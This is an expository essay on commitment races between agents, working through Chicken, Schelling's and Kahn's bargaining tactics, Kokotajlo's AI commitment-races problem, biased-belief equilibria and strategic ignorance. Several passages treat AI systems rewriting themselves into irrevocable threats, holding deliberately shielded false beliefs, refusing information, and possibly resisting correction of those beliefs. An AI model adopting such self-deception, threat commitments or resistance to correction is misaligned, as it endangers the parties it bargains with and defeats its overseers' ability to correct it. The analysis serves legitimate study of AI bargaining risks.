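# False Beliefs, Refused Information and Updateless Policies in Commitment Races

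## Commitments, threats and the race to commit first

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment is a step that fixes an agent's later behaviour, whatever the agent would then prefer. Commitments are useful in bargaining because when one party cannot back down, any concession must come from the other side. But when several parties can commit, each has a reason to do so before learning what the others will do, and their commitments may then clash. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns about the others, though all would do better if everyone waited.

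Writers on AI safety worry about these races because software may be able to bind itself more firmly than a person can, and because AI systems with different goals may one day bargain over very large stakes. An agent could get ahead in such a race by coming to believe something false, such as that its rivals always back down. It could also refuse to find out what its rivals are doing. Or it could adopt a rule and keep to it even with full knowledge of the facts, as so-called updateless agents do. It is still unclear whether AI agents that distort their beliefs or refuse information would make commitment races worse, and whether agents that merely keep to a rule would do any better.

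### The game of Chicken

The usual model is Chicken, a two-player game in which each player wants the other to yield and both lose badly if neither does. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and each can either swerve or dare (drive straight on). The payoffs below follow *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), where winning is worth 0, yielding −1 and a crash −10. If both swerve, each driver loses ε, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Setting ε = 0.5 puts that outcome halfway between winning and yielding. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

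| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the most, given what it believes the others will do. If Alice is sure that Bob will swerve, her best response is to dare, since 0 beats −0.5. If she is sure that he will dare, her best response is to swerve, since −1 beats −10. So there are two outcomes, each with one driver daring and the other swerving, in which neither driver gains by changing their action alone. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria. Each driver prefers the one in which they dare, and the table doesn't determine which will happen.

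In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Suppose Alice believes that Bob will dare with probability *q*. Daring then gives her −10*q* on average, and swerving gives her −0.5(1 − *q*) − *q* = −0.5 − 0.5*q*. The two are equal when *q* = 1/19. She should dare if *q* is lower and swerve if it is higher. If both drivers dare with probability 1/19, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Each then averages −10/19, or about −0.526, and they crash with probability 1/19 × 1/19 = 1/361. Both would do slightly better if they always swerved, but a pact to swerve would be unstable because each driver who trusted it would want to dare.

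A 1 in 361 chance of a crash is small for a single game, but over 250 games the chance of at least one crash is about a half. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, had the same worry about governments. In a passage from *On Escalation* (1965) that The New York Review of Books quoted in July of that year, he warned that war might well come from Chicken "being played once too often".

### Winning by giving up a choice

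If Alice commits to daring before Bob chooses, and Bob can see that she has, he must choose between −10 for daring and −1 for swerving, so he swerves. Just by removing one of her own options, Alice gets 0 instead of averaging −10/19.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this central to his account of bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he describes the tactic as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" (Schelling, 1980). In his example, a man who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. He forfeits $5,000 if he pays more, so any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total. A seller who sees the contract must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

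Threats also depend on commitment. A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, and carrying it out usually hurts the threatener too. Once the victim has refused, the threatener has little reason to go through with it, and a victim who knows this can ignore the threat. A threatener who is already committed to carrying it out is harder to ignore. But the victim can also commit to never giving in, and if the threatener learns of that in time, there is no point in making the threat. The outcome therefore depends largely on who commits first.

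Schelling points out that human commitments tend to be imperfect. The seller could find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and the buyer has to convince the seller that the bet exists. To see what happens without such obstacles, Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. There the first firm offer wins and ends the bargaining. He then makes the parties bargain by letter. A signature binds the writer at once, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross, buyer and seller may have bound themselves to different prices, and there is no sale. The equivalent in Chicken is two drivers who each bind themselves to dare without seeing the other do it, so both get −10.

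Suppose the drivers face the payoffs in the table, but each has one chance to bind before the game starts, and neither sees what the other did until both chances have passed. If only one binds, that driver gets 0 and the other gets −1. If both bind, they crash and each gets −10. If neither binds, they play as before and average −10/19 each. Let *c* be the probability that the other driver binds. Binding then gives an average of −10*c*, and waiting gives −*c* − (10/19)(1 − *c*). These are equal at *c* = 10/181, about 5.5%, so each driver binds with that probability in the equilibrium where both behave alike. Being able to bind lowers the average payoff from −10/19 to −100/181, about −0.552, and raises the overall chance of a crash, including crashes between drivers who did not bind, from 1/361 to 1/181.

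So the option to commit early roughly doubles the danger of a crash and leaves both drivers worse off, although either would be glad to be the only one who had it. The harm arises because each driver must decide whether to commit before knowing whether the other will. If a convention told them which driver should commit and which should wait, nobody would crash.

### Kahn's driver

Kahn also gave the best-known description of how to win at Chicken, which the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* reproduces. His skilful player gets into the car drunk and throws whisky bottles out of the window so that everyone can tell. He wears very dark glasses, so that he plainly cannot see much, and once the car is going fast, he throws out the steering wheel. Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". In extracts published by the Hudson Institute, which he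 founded, he defines this as the idea that there is a rational advantage in irrational conduct, or in the expectation of it.

That label covers too much, because the driver is doing three different things.

Drink distorts the driver's judgement. He can still see the other car and could still turn the wheel, but he may feel certain that he is going to win. Belief distortion means holding a belief that one's evidence does not support, in this case because of its effect on how others behave. In the game above, a driver who has convinced himself that the other driver will dare with a probability below 1/19 will dare himself, whatever the true probability. Schelling describes a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling remarks that the man is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot.

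The driver in dark glasses may reason perfectly well, but he cannot see whether the other driver has thrown out a steering wheel, so throwing it out will not make him swerve. Strategic ignorance means declining to learn something because knowing it would weaken one's position. Similarly, the advantage may go to whichever of Schelling's letter-writers is known to be unreachable by post, because the other's commitment cannot deter him.

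A sober driver with good eyesight could throw out the steering wheel and understand exactly what was happening throughout, so this commitment does not require ignorance.

According to Kahn, these devices work only if the other driver is watching and is not throwing out a wheel at the same moment. A commitment race violates the second condition, and all three devices are then equally disastrous. Whatever makes a device safer also tends to make it useless as a threat. A driver can take off the glasses at the last second, for example, but a rival who expects this has no reason to swerve.

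### Why agents that look only to consequences would race

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, stated the problem in its current form, as a danger for advanced AI. He first wrote that people had been thinking about it since at least 2016, later corrected the date to 2009, and did not claim to have discovered it. The crossing letters show that the basic structure is older still. The later discussion adds agents that can rewrite themselves and predict one another.

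The agents in *The Commitment Races problem* are consequentialists in the narrow sense that they choose actions entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because, when faced with a credible threat, they compare the consequences of complying and refusing and ignore the fact that the threat was malicious. This reasoning makes them eager to commit before others do and helpless once others have committed.

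In ordinary life, reputation holds this in check. Even a pure consequentialist will not hand over lunch money to a schoolyard bully if doing so invites more bullying next week. This effect is weaker when the stakes of a single encounter are very high or when few others are watching. Repeated interaction does not guarantee safety either. Kokotajlo points to the folk theorem, under which patient players in repeated games can get stuck in a very wide range of arrangements, including lopsided ones. An agent that commits early can still push the others towards an arrangement that suits it.

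Agents also have a reason to wait, because they will know more and choose their commitments better. Kokotajlo compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing either to pass, which makes a pot of money grow, or to end the game and take the larger share. Both do well if they pass for a long time, but each does even better by stopping one turn before the other would. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier turn leads the first player to end the game immediately. Similarly, agents in a commitment race would all gain from learning more before they commit, but each is tempted to commit a little sooner than the rest.

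### What "first" means

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the others when it chooses, not on clock time. Each agent learns and makes choices along its own timeline, and a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. An AI built ten years after another could therefore still be first, if the older system worked out what the newer one would insist on before settling its own course. Knowing more doesn't protect an agent either, because a rival that knows nothing about it and resolves on "my terms or war" can get its way even if the agent knows everything, including that resolve. Ignorance, or a convenient false belief, might therefore look attractive to an agent in a race.

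The game in Macé and colleagues shows the point with the table above. Bob now moves first, and Alice sees his move before she makes hers. But Bob can perfectly predict her policy, which is a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. Alice has four policies to choose from, because she can swerve or dare in response to each of his two moves. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, Bob's best response is to dare, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to copy his move, he also swerves, but then she swerves too and gets −0.5. Alice wins by always daring, even though she moves second, because Bob's choice depends on her policy.

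Her winning policy has an awkward feature. Should Bob dare after all, sticking to it costs her 10 where swerving would cost 1.

How much that matters depends on her prior, the probabilities she assigns before taking a given piece of information into account, in this case Bob's move. Suppose she assigns probability *p* to Bob daring no matter what. Always daring is then worth −10*p* to her, while swerving when he dares is worth −1, so always daring is better only if *p* is below 1/10. An agent that commits early bases its commitment on whatever prior it has at the time, and if it formed that prior carelessly, it will still act on the resulting policy later.

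### Why software might commit more easily

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo doubts that AI systems will avoid them as well as people do. A person cannot take on a lifelong vow of revenge at will. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she could not bind herself to do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its own code. It could adopt a grim trigger, a rule of cooperating until the other side defects once and punishing forever after. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people are, and may care less about reputation if they do not expect to live among powerful peers. Kokotajlo adds that brutal threats do occur among humans, especially where there is anarchy, and that matching the human record would be a poor standard.

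These arguments rest on plausibility, and they are stronger for firmness than for credibility. It is easy to accept that code can make a commitment firm. But Schelling's buyer also had to show the seller his contract, and it is less obvious that one AI system could verify what another has written into itself. Kokotajlo thinks credibility will be easier too, especially where agents never communicate and each reasons about the other's reasoning, so that bluffing is impossible. This assumes that such systems will be able to understand each other's reasoning very well.

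His main example involves no aggression on either side. Two AI systems think about game theory and commitment races, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. When the two systems meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

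A small example shows how the clash can arise. Suppose systems A and B must divide 100 units of a resource, and neither gets anything without a deal. A can use all 100 units, but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 66⅔ and B 33⅓, two-thirds of what each could have used. If A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B the Nash standard, A asks for 66⅔ and B asks for 50. Each asks for what is fair by its own standard and sees the other's request as bullying that it has committed to punish. If the standards were swapped, A would ask for 50 and B for 33⅓, and both requests could be met. Neither system could have known which case it was in, because each committed before learning that the other existed.

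Kokotajlo described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and said he was not certain that the problem was a big one, though in September 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to be thinking about. An obvious objection is that systems clever enough to rewrite themselves would see such an outcome coming. He replied that the pressure to commit acts on them early, when they may not yet be that clever.

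## The case that false beliefs win races and make them worse

In the game of Chicken above, a driver will dare if she thinks there is less than a 1 in 19 chance that the other driver will. Suppose Alice is certain that Bob always yields, and nothing she sees on the road can change her mind. She will drive straight on because that looks best to her. Bob may know that she is wrong about him, but if he also knows that she will act on her belief, he has to swerve, just as he would if she had thrown out her steering wheel.

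This works only if Bob can see what Alice believes, and if she keeps the belief whatever happens and acts on it. Current AI systems may not reliably act on their beliefs. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) cites reports that agents based on language models struggle to update their beliefs and to act in line with them, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looks for these failures in models' internal representations.

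Once Bob has swerved, Alice's belief has come true. Her evidence did not support it when she adopted it, but by acting on it she made Bob behave as she expected. She will therefore never learn from winning that she was wrong, and will find out only when she meets someone who doesn't yield.

### Choosing what to believe

Now suppose that both drivers can do this. Before the game, each chooses between accurate beliefs and a fixed belief that the other always yields. They choose at the same time, and then each sees the other's choice. A person might find it hard to choose a belief this way, but a developer could choose one for an AI system that bargains on its behalf.

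| | Bob keeps accurate beliefs | Bob distorts his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps accurate beliefs | −10/19, −10/19 | −1, 0 |
| Alice distorts her beliefs | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

The top left cell assumes that two accurate drivers go on to play the equilibrium in which each dares with probability 1/19.

This is another game of Chicken, with distorting in place of daring. Its payoffs match those of the earlier example where each driver had one chance to bind, so the result is the same. When both drivers behave alike, each distorts with probability 10/181, and the chance of a crash roughly doubles, from 0.28% to 0.55%. In more than half of those crashes, both drivers were certain of winning.

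In two other equilibria, one driver distorts and the other doesn't, and nobody crashes. The drivers will reach one of these if Alice adopts her belief first and Bob sees it while he can still choose his own. Bob then does best to keep accurate beliefs and swerve. He gets −1, which is worse than the −10/19 he would get if neither had distorted. As with binding, the danger comes from choosing before seeing the other side's choice.

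Distortion can make matters worse even among agents that can already rewrite their own code, because an agent may be able to adopt a false belief before it can bind itself in other ways. This adds an earlier race to the existing one. Suppose the drivers first choose their beliefs and then, if neither has distorted, each gets one chance to bind. Two accurate drivers now have an expected payoff of only −100/181, because they still face the binding stage. This raises the probability that each distorts to 100/1729, about 5.8%, and the overall chance of a crash to about 0.82%.

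The chance of a crash rises with each further stage. It is about 2.7% with ten stages in all and approaches 1/19, or 5.3%, as the number of stages grows. It never exceeds 1/19 because at that limit each driver's average payoff is −1, which she could have had by yielding at the start. With many stages, the drivers therefore lose nearly everything they could hope to gain from the contest. These figures assume that both drivers choose simultaneously at every stage and have no convention about who should give way.

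### Biased-belief equilibrium

Complete certainty is a crude distortion of belief. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) develops a theory that also covers milder distortions.

They give each player *i* a distortion function, ψ*ᵢ*. If the other player's strategy is *sⱼ*, player *i* believes it is ψ*ᵢ*(*sⱼ*). For an accurate player, ψ*ᵢ*(*sⱼ*) is *sⱼ*. A "blind" player has the same belief whatever the other does, like Alice, who is certain that Bob yields. The function must be continuous, so that a small change in what Bob does causes only a small change in what Alice thinks he does. In the main version of the theory, it must also be monotone. If Bob becomes more inclined to swerve, Alice may misjudge how much more, but she can't think he has become less inclined.

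Heller and Winter's biased-belief equilibrium consists of two distortion functions and two strategies. Each player's strategy must be a best response to what that player believes about the other. Each distortion function must be a best response to the other player's distortion function, measured by the payoffs players actually get, which may differ from what they expect.

Testing the second condition means replacing Alice's distortion function with another and letting both players adjust until each again responds as well as possible to what they perceive. If her real payoff is no higher than before, the change was not worth making. But the players may be able to settle on several outcomes. The strong version of the equilibrium requires that Alice gain in none of them, and the weak version that she fail to gain in at least one. The main version requires that she fail to gain in at least one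 plausible outcome. An outcome is implausible if Bob changes his behaviour even though he perceives no change in hers and his old behaviour would still have worked. Heller and Winter show that without either monotonicity or plausibility, large classes of games have so many equilibria that the theory predicts very little.

Their weak version is equivalent to a game much like the one in the table. Two principals with accurate beliefs each choose a distortion function for an agent, so nobody has to deceive themselves. The agents then play, and each can observe how the other's beliefs are biased.

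Chicken is a game of strategic substitutes, so the more one player yields, the less the other wants to. For games of this kind, Heller and Winter prove that in any biased-belief equilibrium each player yields no more than would be best against the other's real behaviour. Outside extreme cases, players also think wishfully, never underestimating how much the other yields. An agent that expects its rival to yield will yield less itself, which pushes the rival to yield more.

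Their analysis of Chicken, which they also call the hawk-dove game, allows many more crashes than the simple choice between accuracy and certainty. Suppose each driver dares 20% of the time but believes that the other dares exactly 1 time in 19. At that rate daring and swerving look equally good, so each is willing to keep mixing them. They crash in 4% of games and average −0.88 each. Alice would do worse if she dropped her illusion and drove more carefully, because Bob's distortion works in only one direction. He doesn't notice if she dares more often than usual, but if she becomes more careful, he notices and dares every time, which leaves her with −1 at best.

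This can go on until each driver averages −1, at which point they might as well yield. Each then dares about 23% of the time, and the chance of a crash is 1/19. The game with many stages has the same ceiling for the same reason. The two drivers' payoffs add up to −1 in every outcome except a crash, so if they crashed more often than 1 time in 19, at least one of them would average less than −1 and would do better to yield.

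Two drivers who are both blindly certain of winning are not in equilibrium, because either could raise his payoff from −10 to −1 by seeing the other accurately. This is reassuring if beliefs adjust over many games to the payoffs they actually produce, but it doesn't help two agents that meet only once.

Heller and Winter also prove that every game has an equilibrium with one blind player and one accurate player, in which the blind player gets the best payoff it could have got by committing first to a strategy that is a best response to something. They illustrate this with two firms that sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output. With accurate beliefs, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm is certain that the other will produce nothing, it produces 1/2. The other firm sees this and cuts its output to 1/4, so the first earns 1/8 and the second earns 1/16. Unlike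 Alice's belief, this one stays false after it has worked, because the rival is still producing. If both firms held it, each would produce 1/2 and the price would fall to zero.

In the same example, with milder optimism, the more wishful firm earns more, but both firms earn less if they become more wishful together. At the greatest shared optimism that can last in equilibrium, each firm earns about 1/16, down from 1/9.

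In other games false beliefs can benefit everyone. *Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) describes two firms with competing products whose analysts may underestimate how many customers a price rise would drive away. With accurate analysts, each firm earns 277. With suitably biased ones, both firms charge more and each earns 375. Both gain because prices are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm raises its price, the other wants to do the same. With strategic substitutes, all the firms end up worse off than if all had used accurate estimates. Chicken is a game of strategic substitutes, so false beliefs are harmful there too.

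Nobody in Berman and Heller's model needs to favor biased analysts on purpose. Firms tend to fire their analysts when profits are low, and the biased ones keep their jobs. A developer that kept whichever AI agents had bargained most successfully could likewise select for false beliefs without knowing it.

### Hope and fear as reasons to hurry

In all these cases, the belief commits the agent. A false belief can also make an agent rush to commit itself in some other way, such as by changing its code. The rival then needs to see only the commitment, not the belief behind it.

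Wishful thinking has this effect when it makes an early threat look less risky than it is. In the earlier example with one chance to bind, binding was worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver would also bind was below 10/181. Suppose the real chance is 20%, but Alice thinks it is 2%. She binds and averages −2, when she could have averaged about −0.62 by waiting. If Bob is equally hopeful, both bind and a crash is certain. Alice's belief is a mistake that gives her no advantage over Bob here, and one might expect agents that make it to die out.

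Whether false beliefs win races depends on how much damage conflict does. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) model two contestants who each decide whether to claim a resource worth *r*. A lone claimant gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each contestant misjudges the other's strength to some extent and may also overrate or underrate their own. Rivals can't see a contestant's bias about their own strength, so it doesn't deter them. Successful types then spread through the population.

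In the basic version of the model, everyone ends up overconfident if *r* is more than 1.5 times *c*. If *r* is less than a third of *c*, underconfidence replaces overconfidence. Between these values, overconfident and underconfident contestants can coexist, and unbiased ones can survive if errors about rivals are small. In the game of Chicken above, a driver who dares can gain 1 compared with yielding, or lose 9 in a crash. The comparison with Johnson and Fowler's model is loose, since nobody wins a crash, but it suggests that evolution would favour timid drivers.

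That is reassuring only if agents have learned from contests as harmful as the ones they will face. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have kept a tendency toward overconfidence from times when fighting did less harm relative to the value of the prize. An AI system trained mainly on contests that did little harm might likewise remain overconfident in a more harmful one. In their model, agents are also more overconfident when they are less certain about their opponent.

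Fear can hasten commitment too, though its effect depends on timing. If Alice thinks that Bob will commit soon unless she commits first, she has a reason to hurry. But if she thinks that he may be committing right now, she has a reason to hold back, because they will crash if they both commit.

Suppose that Alice has one chance to bind, now, while Bob has one chance now and another after he has seen what she did. Let *k* be the probability that he binds now, and *f* the probability that he would use his later chance if neither had bound yet. Binding gives Alice an average of −10*k*. Waiting gives her −*k* − (1 − *k*)[*f* + (10/19)(1 − *f*)]. If Bob would never use his later chance, binding is worthwhile for her only when *k* is below 10/181, as before. If he would certainly use it, binding is worthwhile up to *k* = 1/10. So the fear of coming second can make Alice accept almost twice the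 risk of a crash. With *k* at 8%, for example, she should wait if Bob would never use his later chance, but she will bind if she wrongly thinks he is certain to use it. The most dangerous combination is to underestimate *k* and overestimate *f*, because both errors make binding look better than it is.

The fear is sometimes justified, since the consequentialists in *The Commitment Races problem* would certainly take a later chance to commit against a rival who had not yet committed. Exaggerated fear is most harmful between agents that would otherwise have waited, because each may rush to commit to prevent a move that the other never planned to make. Kokotajlo considers the objection that an AI system that fell for the argument for committing first would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this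 is right but would not count on it.

### What a false belief costs

A fixed belief also affects decisions that don't involve the rival it was meant to influence. Alice will sometimes meet drivers who dare regardless, perhaps because they can't see what she believes or have already thrown out their own steering wheels. A driver with accurate beliefs would recognize them and swerve, losing 1, but Alice dares and loses 10. If everyone else she meets has accurate beliefs and yields to her, her belief benefits her only while fewer than 10 in 181 drivers are stubborn. The calculation is the same as for binding, and it means that each new driver who copies her makes the belief less useful to everyone who holds it.

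*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies this problem for agents that play several games without being told which one they are in. It identifies a condition on the games under which no single fixed belief, held in every game, can outperform accurate beliefs, because what it gains in one game it loses in others.

A more flexible error can escape this limit. He and Libgober construct an agent with an illusion of control, which thinks that results depend only on its own actions. In Chicken, such an agent would believe that daring brings 0 and swerving brings −1, so it would dare. In another game, it would draw a different conclusion from its experience. Against opponents with accurate beliefs, it ends up making the best available commitment in each game without understanding that it is making one. Bad decisions elsewhere are therefore a strong objection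 to simple dogmas, but a weaker one to delusions that adapt to the situation. He and Libgober assume that agents can tell which type of opponent they are facing.

That assumption matters because a belief can deter a rival only if the rival can see it. Suppose Bob notices Alice's certainty with probability *v*, and otherwise dares 1 time in 19 as usual. She then averages −(10/19)(1 − *v*). Her advantage over an accurate driver is (10/19)*v*, which falls to zero as *v* does. Heller and Winter find the same pattern with their two firms. The stubborn firm earns 1/8 if its rival always notices a change in its beliefs, 0.12 if the rival notices half the time, and 1/9, the ordinary profit, if the rival never does.

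If the advantage comes from being seen to hold a false belief, it may be better to pretend to hold it. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) simulated contests over resources and found that bluffing offers a clear though risky advantage, while overconfidence can harm the overconfident. Bluffing also tended to evolve to a higher level than overconfidence. A bluffer can still back down when the bluff fails, which a true believer will not do. Actually distorting one's beliefs therefore makes most sense when a rival would see through any pretence, as Kokotajlo expects among AI systems that can follow one another's reasoning. Such systems might also see each other's distortions in time to avoid a clash, but only if one of them checked the other's beliefs before fixing its own.

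In commitment races, people worry most that such a belief is hard to correct. If evidence could change Alice's mind, Bob could show her that he was not going to yield, and then he would have no reason to swerve. So her threat works only if her belief survives the same evidence that would warn her of a crash. She may watch Bob throw out his steering wheel and think it is a trick. Heller and Winter mention several things that could keep a human belief this rigid, including biased news sources, passionate ideology and traits such as narcissism. A developer might do the same in an AI system by shielding the belief from further learning.

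The developer could plan to restore accurate beliefs after the encounter. This would not weaken the threat, since Bob cares only about what Alice will do when they meet. It would also keep the false belief from spoiling later decisions, provided that the system had not learned to resist the correction, which it would see as replacing a truth with an error. But it would not prevent a crash in the encounter itself. A sober driver who had thrown out her steering wheel would know she was in danger and could sound the horn, whereas Alice sees no need to because she is certain that Bob is about to swerve.

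## The case for refusing information, by the threatener and by the target

Alice can make herself hard to deter without deceiving herself. If she refuses to see what Bob does, like the driver who wears dark glasses in Kahn's account of the game of chicken, his actions can't sway her, and her beliefs about him may still fit her evidence. A driver might wear the glasses to force a win, or only to stop others from pushing her around, and these two motives have nearly opposite effects on a commitment race.

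### Why information can do harm

Someone who decides alone and reasons perfectly never loses by learning something for free, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. Taneva and Wiseman (2025) point out in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* that ignorance can help a player in a game because the other players respond to it. To benefit, she has to refuse the information publicly and irreversibly. A secret refusal doesn't change anyone else's behaviour and only makes her own choice less informed.

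In one example, a government agency needs one of two internet systems and publishes a report that lets bidders work out which one. A small firm that reads the report will invest in the right system and bid low. Its large rival expects this and bids low too, which leaves the small firm with a payoff of 1. If the small firm instead visibly submits its bid before the report comes out, investing would be a gamble, so it doesn't invest and bids high. The rival can then bid high too, and the small firm's payoff is 2.

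An adviser who knows too much can do the same kind of harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) credits Schelling with the general point. It describes a defender who can guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
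|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, the defender declines to guess, the attacker plays R, and the defender gets 3. Now suppose an AI on her side knows the state and truthfully tells her in private. Knowing the state raises her payoff by 1 whichever move the attacker makes. But the attacker knows about the AI, expects her to guess correctly and switches to L, which lowers her payoff by 2. She ends up with 2, less than she gets without the AI.

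In another of their examples, the AI knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can speak only in public. If she is strong, the AI will say so, because that scares the attacker off. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, and the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would have been safe if the AI had bound itself beforehand to say nothing. Merely intending to stay silent would not help, because the AI would have reason to speak whenever she was strong.

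The same thing happens in Chicken. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Bob has already bound himself to dare, and Alice has one chance to bind. If she looks first, she can swerve if he has bound and otherwise bind and win, which gives her an average payoff of −0.05. Binding without looking averages −0.5, and not binding at all averages −0.55. Looking is therefore best if Bob's behaviour is held fixed. But if Bob knows that she will look, he will bind before she does and she will get −1, whereas if he knows that she will bind without looking, he will swerve and she will get 0.

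### The threatener who will not look

A threatener therefore has a reason to avoid any information that could lead it to drop its threat. Schelling describes a husband and wife arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner. The wife wins if she announces where she is going and hangs up. Schelling also notes that a firm that hands debts owed to it to a collection agency can no longer hear the debtors' pleas or threats.

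Refusing information lets Alice be stubborn without holding a false belief. Her judgement stays sound elsewhere, and she can still consider how risky the road is in general. Unlike the hopeful driver who mistook a 20% chance of meeting a bound rival for 2%, she will not bind herself at those odds. If many drivers are like Alice, the risk of meeting a bound rival deters each of them from binding.

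They crash in only 1 game out of 181, the rate worked out earlier for two drivers who each get one chance to bind unseen. Those drivers couldn't see each other's commitments, while these have a perfect view of each other and choose not to look. That choice puts them in the same position as the letter-writers whose letters crossed.

Refusing information also disables the victim's best defence, a commitment to never give in, because the threatener won't find out about it. Once the victim has made this commitment, the threat can't change anything, and Schelling observes in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that it only makes the mutual disaster certain.

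The honesty is also hard to maintain. To know whether the chance of meeting a bound rival is 2% or 20%, an agent has to keep learning about rivals in general, and what it learns may show that binding is a bad bet. A threatener that wants nothing to dissuade it must refuse that information as well, so it has to stop learning early and act on whatever estimate it has by then. It then differs from a deluded agent mainly in knowing that its estimate may be out of date.

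An outsider who informs both sides might still fail to prevent the crash. Taneva and Wiseman prove that being able to refuse information can leave every player worse off, even when the person supplying the information is trying to maximise the players' payoffs.

### The target who cannot be reached

A target has a different reason to refuse information. Nobody gains by threatening someone who can't receive the threat. Schelling remarks that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. He also suggests, while admitting that it may be impractical, that a law confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives would make ransoms much harder to collect. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, which Schelling also discusses, Angelo has no reason to torture his prisoner until the man's sister comes to plead for him, which gives Angelo someone to threaten.

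In the standing game, suppose Bob can bind himself before Alice chooses. If she can see him do it, he binds, she swerves and gets −1, and nobody crashes. If he knows beforehand that she can't see, binding won't affect her choice, so they in effect choose at the same time. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each gets −10/19 on average, but they crash 1 time in 361. In that case, the glasses leave Alice 9/19 (about 0.47) better off and Bob 10/19 worse off. The glasses don't guarantee this result, because Bob still wins if both drivers expect him to dare.

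All this depends on Bob's learning about the glasses in time. If he has already bound himself and Alice goes on randomising, they will crash 1 time in 19. But someone who shuts out a threat usually means to carry on with whatever the threat was supposed to stop. If Alice put on the glasses to stand firm, and does so, a crash is then certain. Schelling says that the target must show disbelief or obstinacy before the threatener is committed, and that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good. He suggests elsewhere that soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact and not blush at the jeers, so that the crowd can see that no messages are getting through.

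If there is more than a 1 in 19 chance that Bob missed Alice's glasses and bound himself, her best response is to swerve even with them on, so they gain her nothing. In this game, a target's refusal of information is therefore useful only if the threatener notices it at least about 95% of the time.

Bob must also believe that she won't peek. Once he has made his move, seeing it can only help her, since it might save her from a crash. He will therefore expect her to peek unless something prevents it, much as the attacker in the AI example expects the adviser to speak. Schelling takes the remedy from the secret ballot, where secrecy protects voters from intimidation because it is compulsory. If voters could choose to prove how they had voted, someone could force them to. The ballot hides the voter's own information, whereas she would be refusing information about Bob's move, but the logic is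 the same.

A target that shut out every message would miss offers and warnings as well as threats, but it can be more selective. Schelling imagines negotiators who are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars and have no authority even to take notice of other goods. The other side can still bargain with them about cheese, but it can't bring a punitive tariff on something else into the talks.

Unlike the threatener's refusal, the target's refusal removes the reward for committing first. If Bob expects to meet only drivers in dark glasses, he has no reason to hurry. But he can't tell from the glasses alone whether Alice just wants to avoid being threatened or has already thrown out her own steering wheel.

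### When the view is only blurred

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the first mover's advantage, which suggests that complete blindness may be unnecessary. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim in the following game between two firms, with the leader's payoff first.

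| | Follower gives way | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both choose at once, the leader does better by holding back, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader expands, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 4.80.

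Suppose that the follower's observation of the leader's move is wrong 1% of the time, and that the follower is certain the leader has expanded. If the follower sees the leader hold back, it will assume the observation is wrong and give way anyway. But then the leader can hold back unpunished and earn 6.40, so the follower had no good reason to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is the one from simultaneous play.

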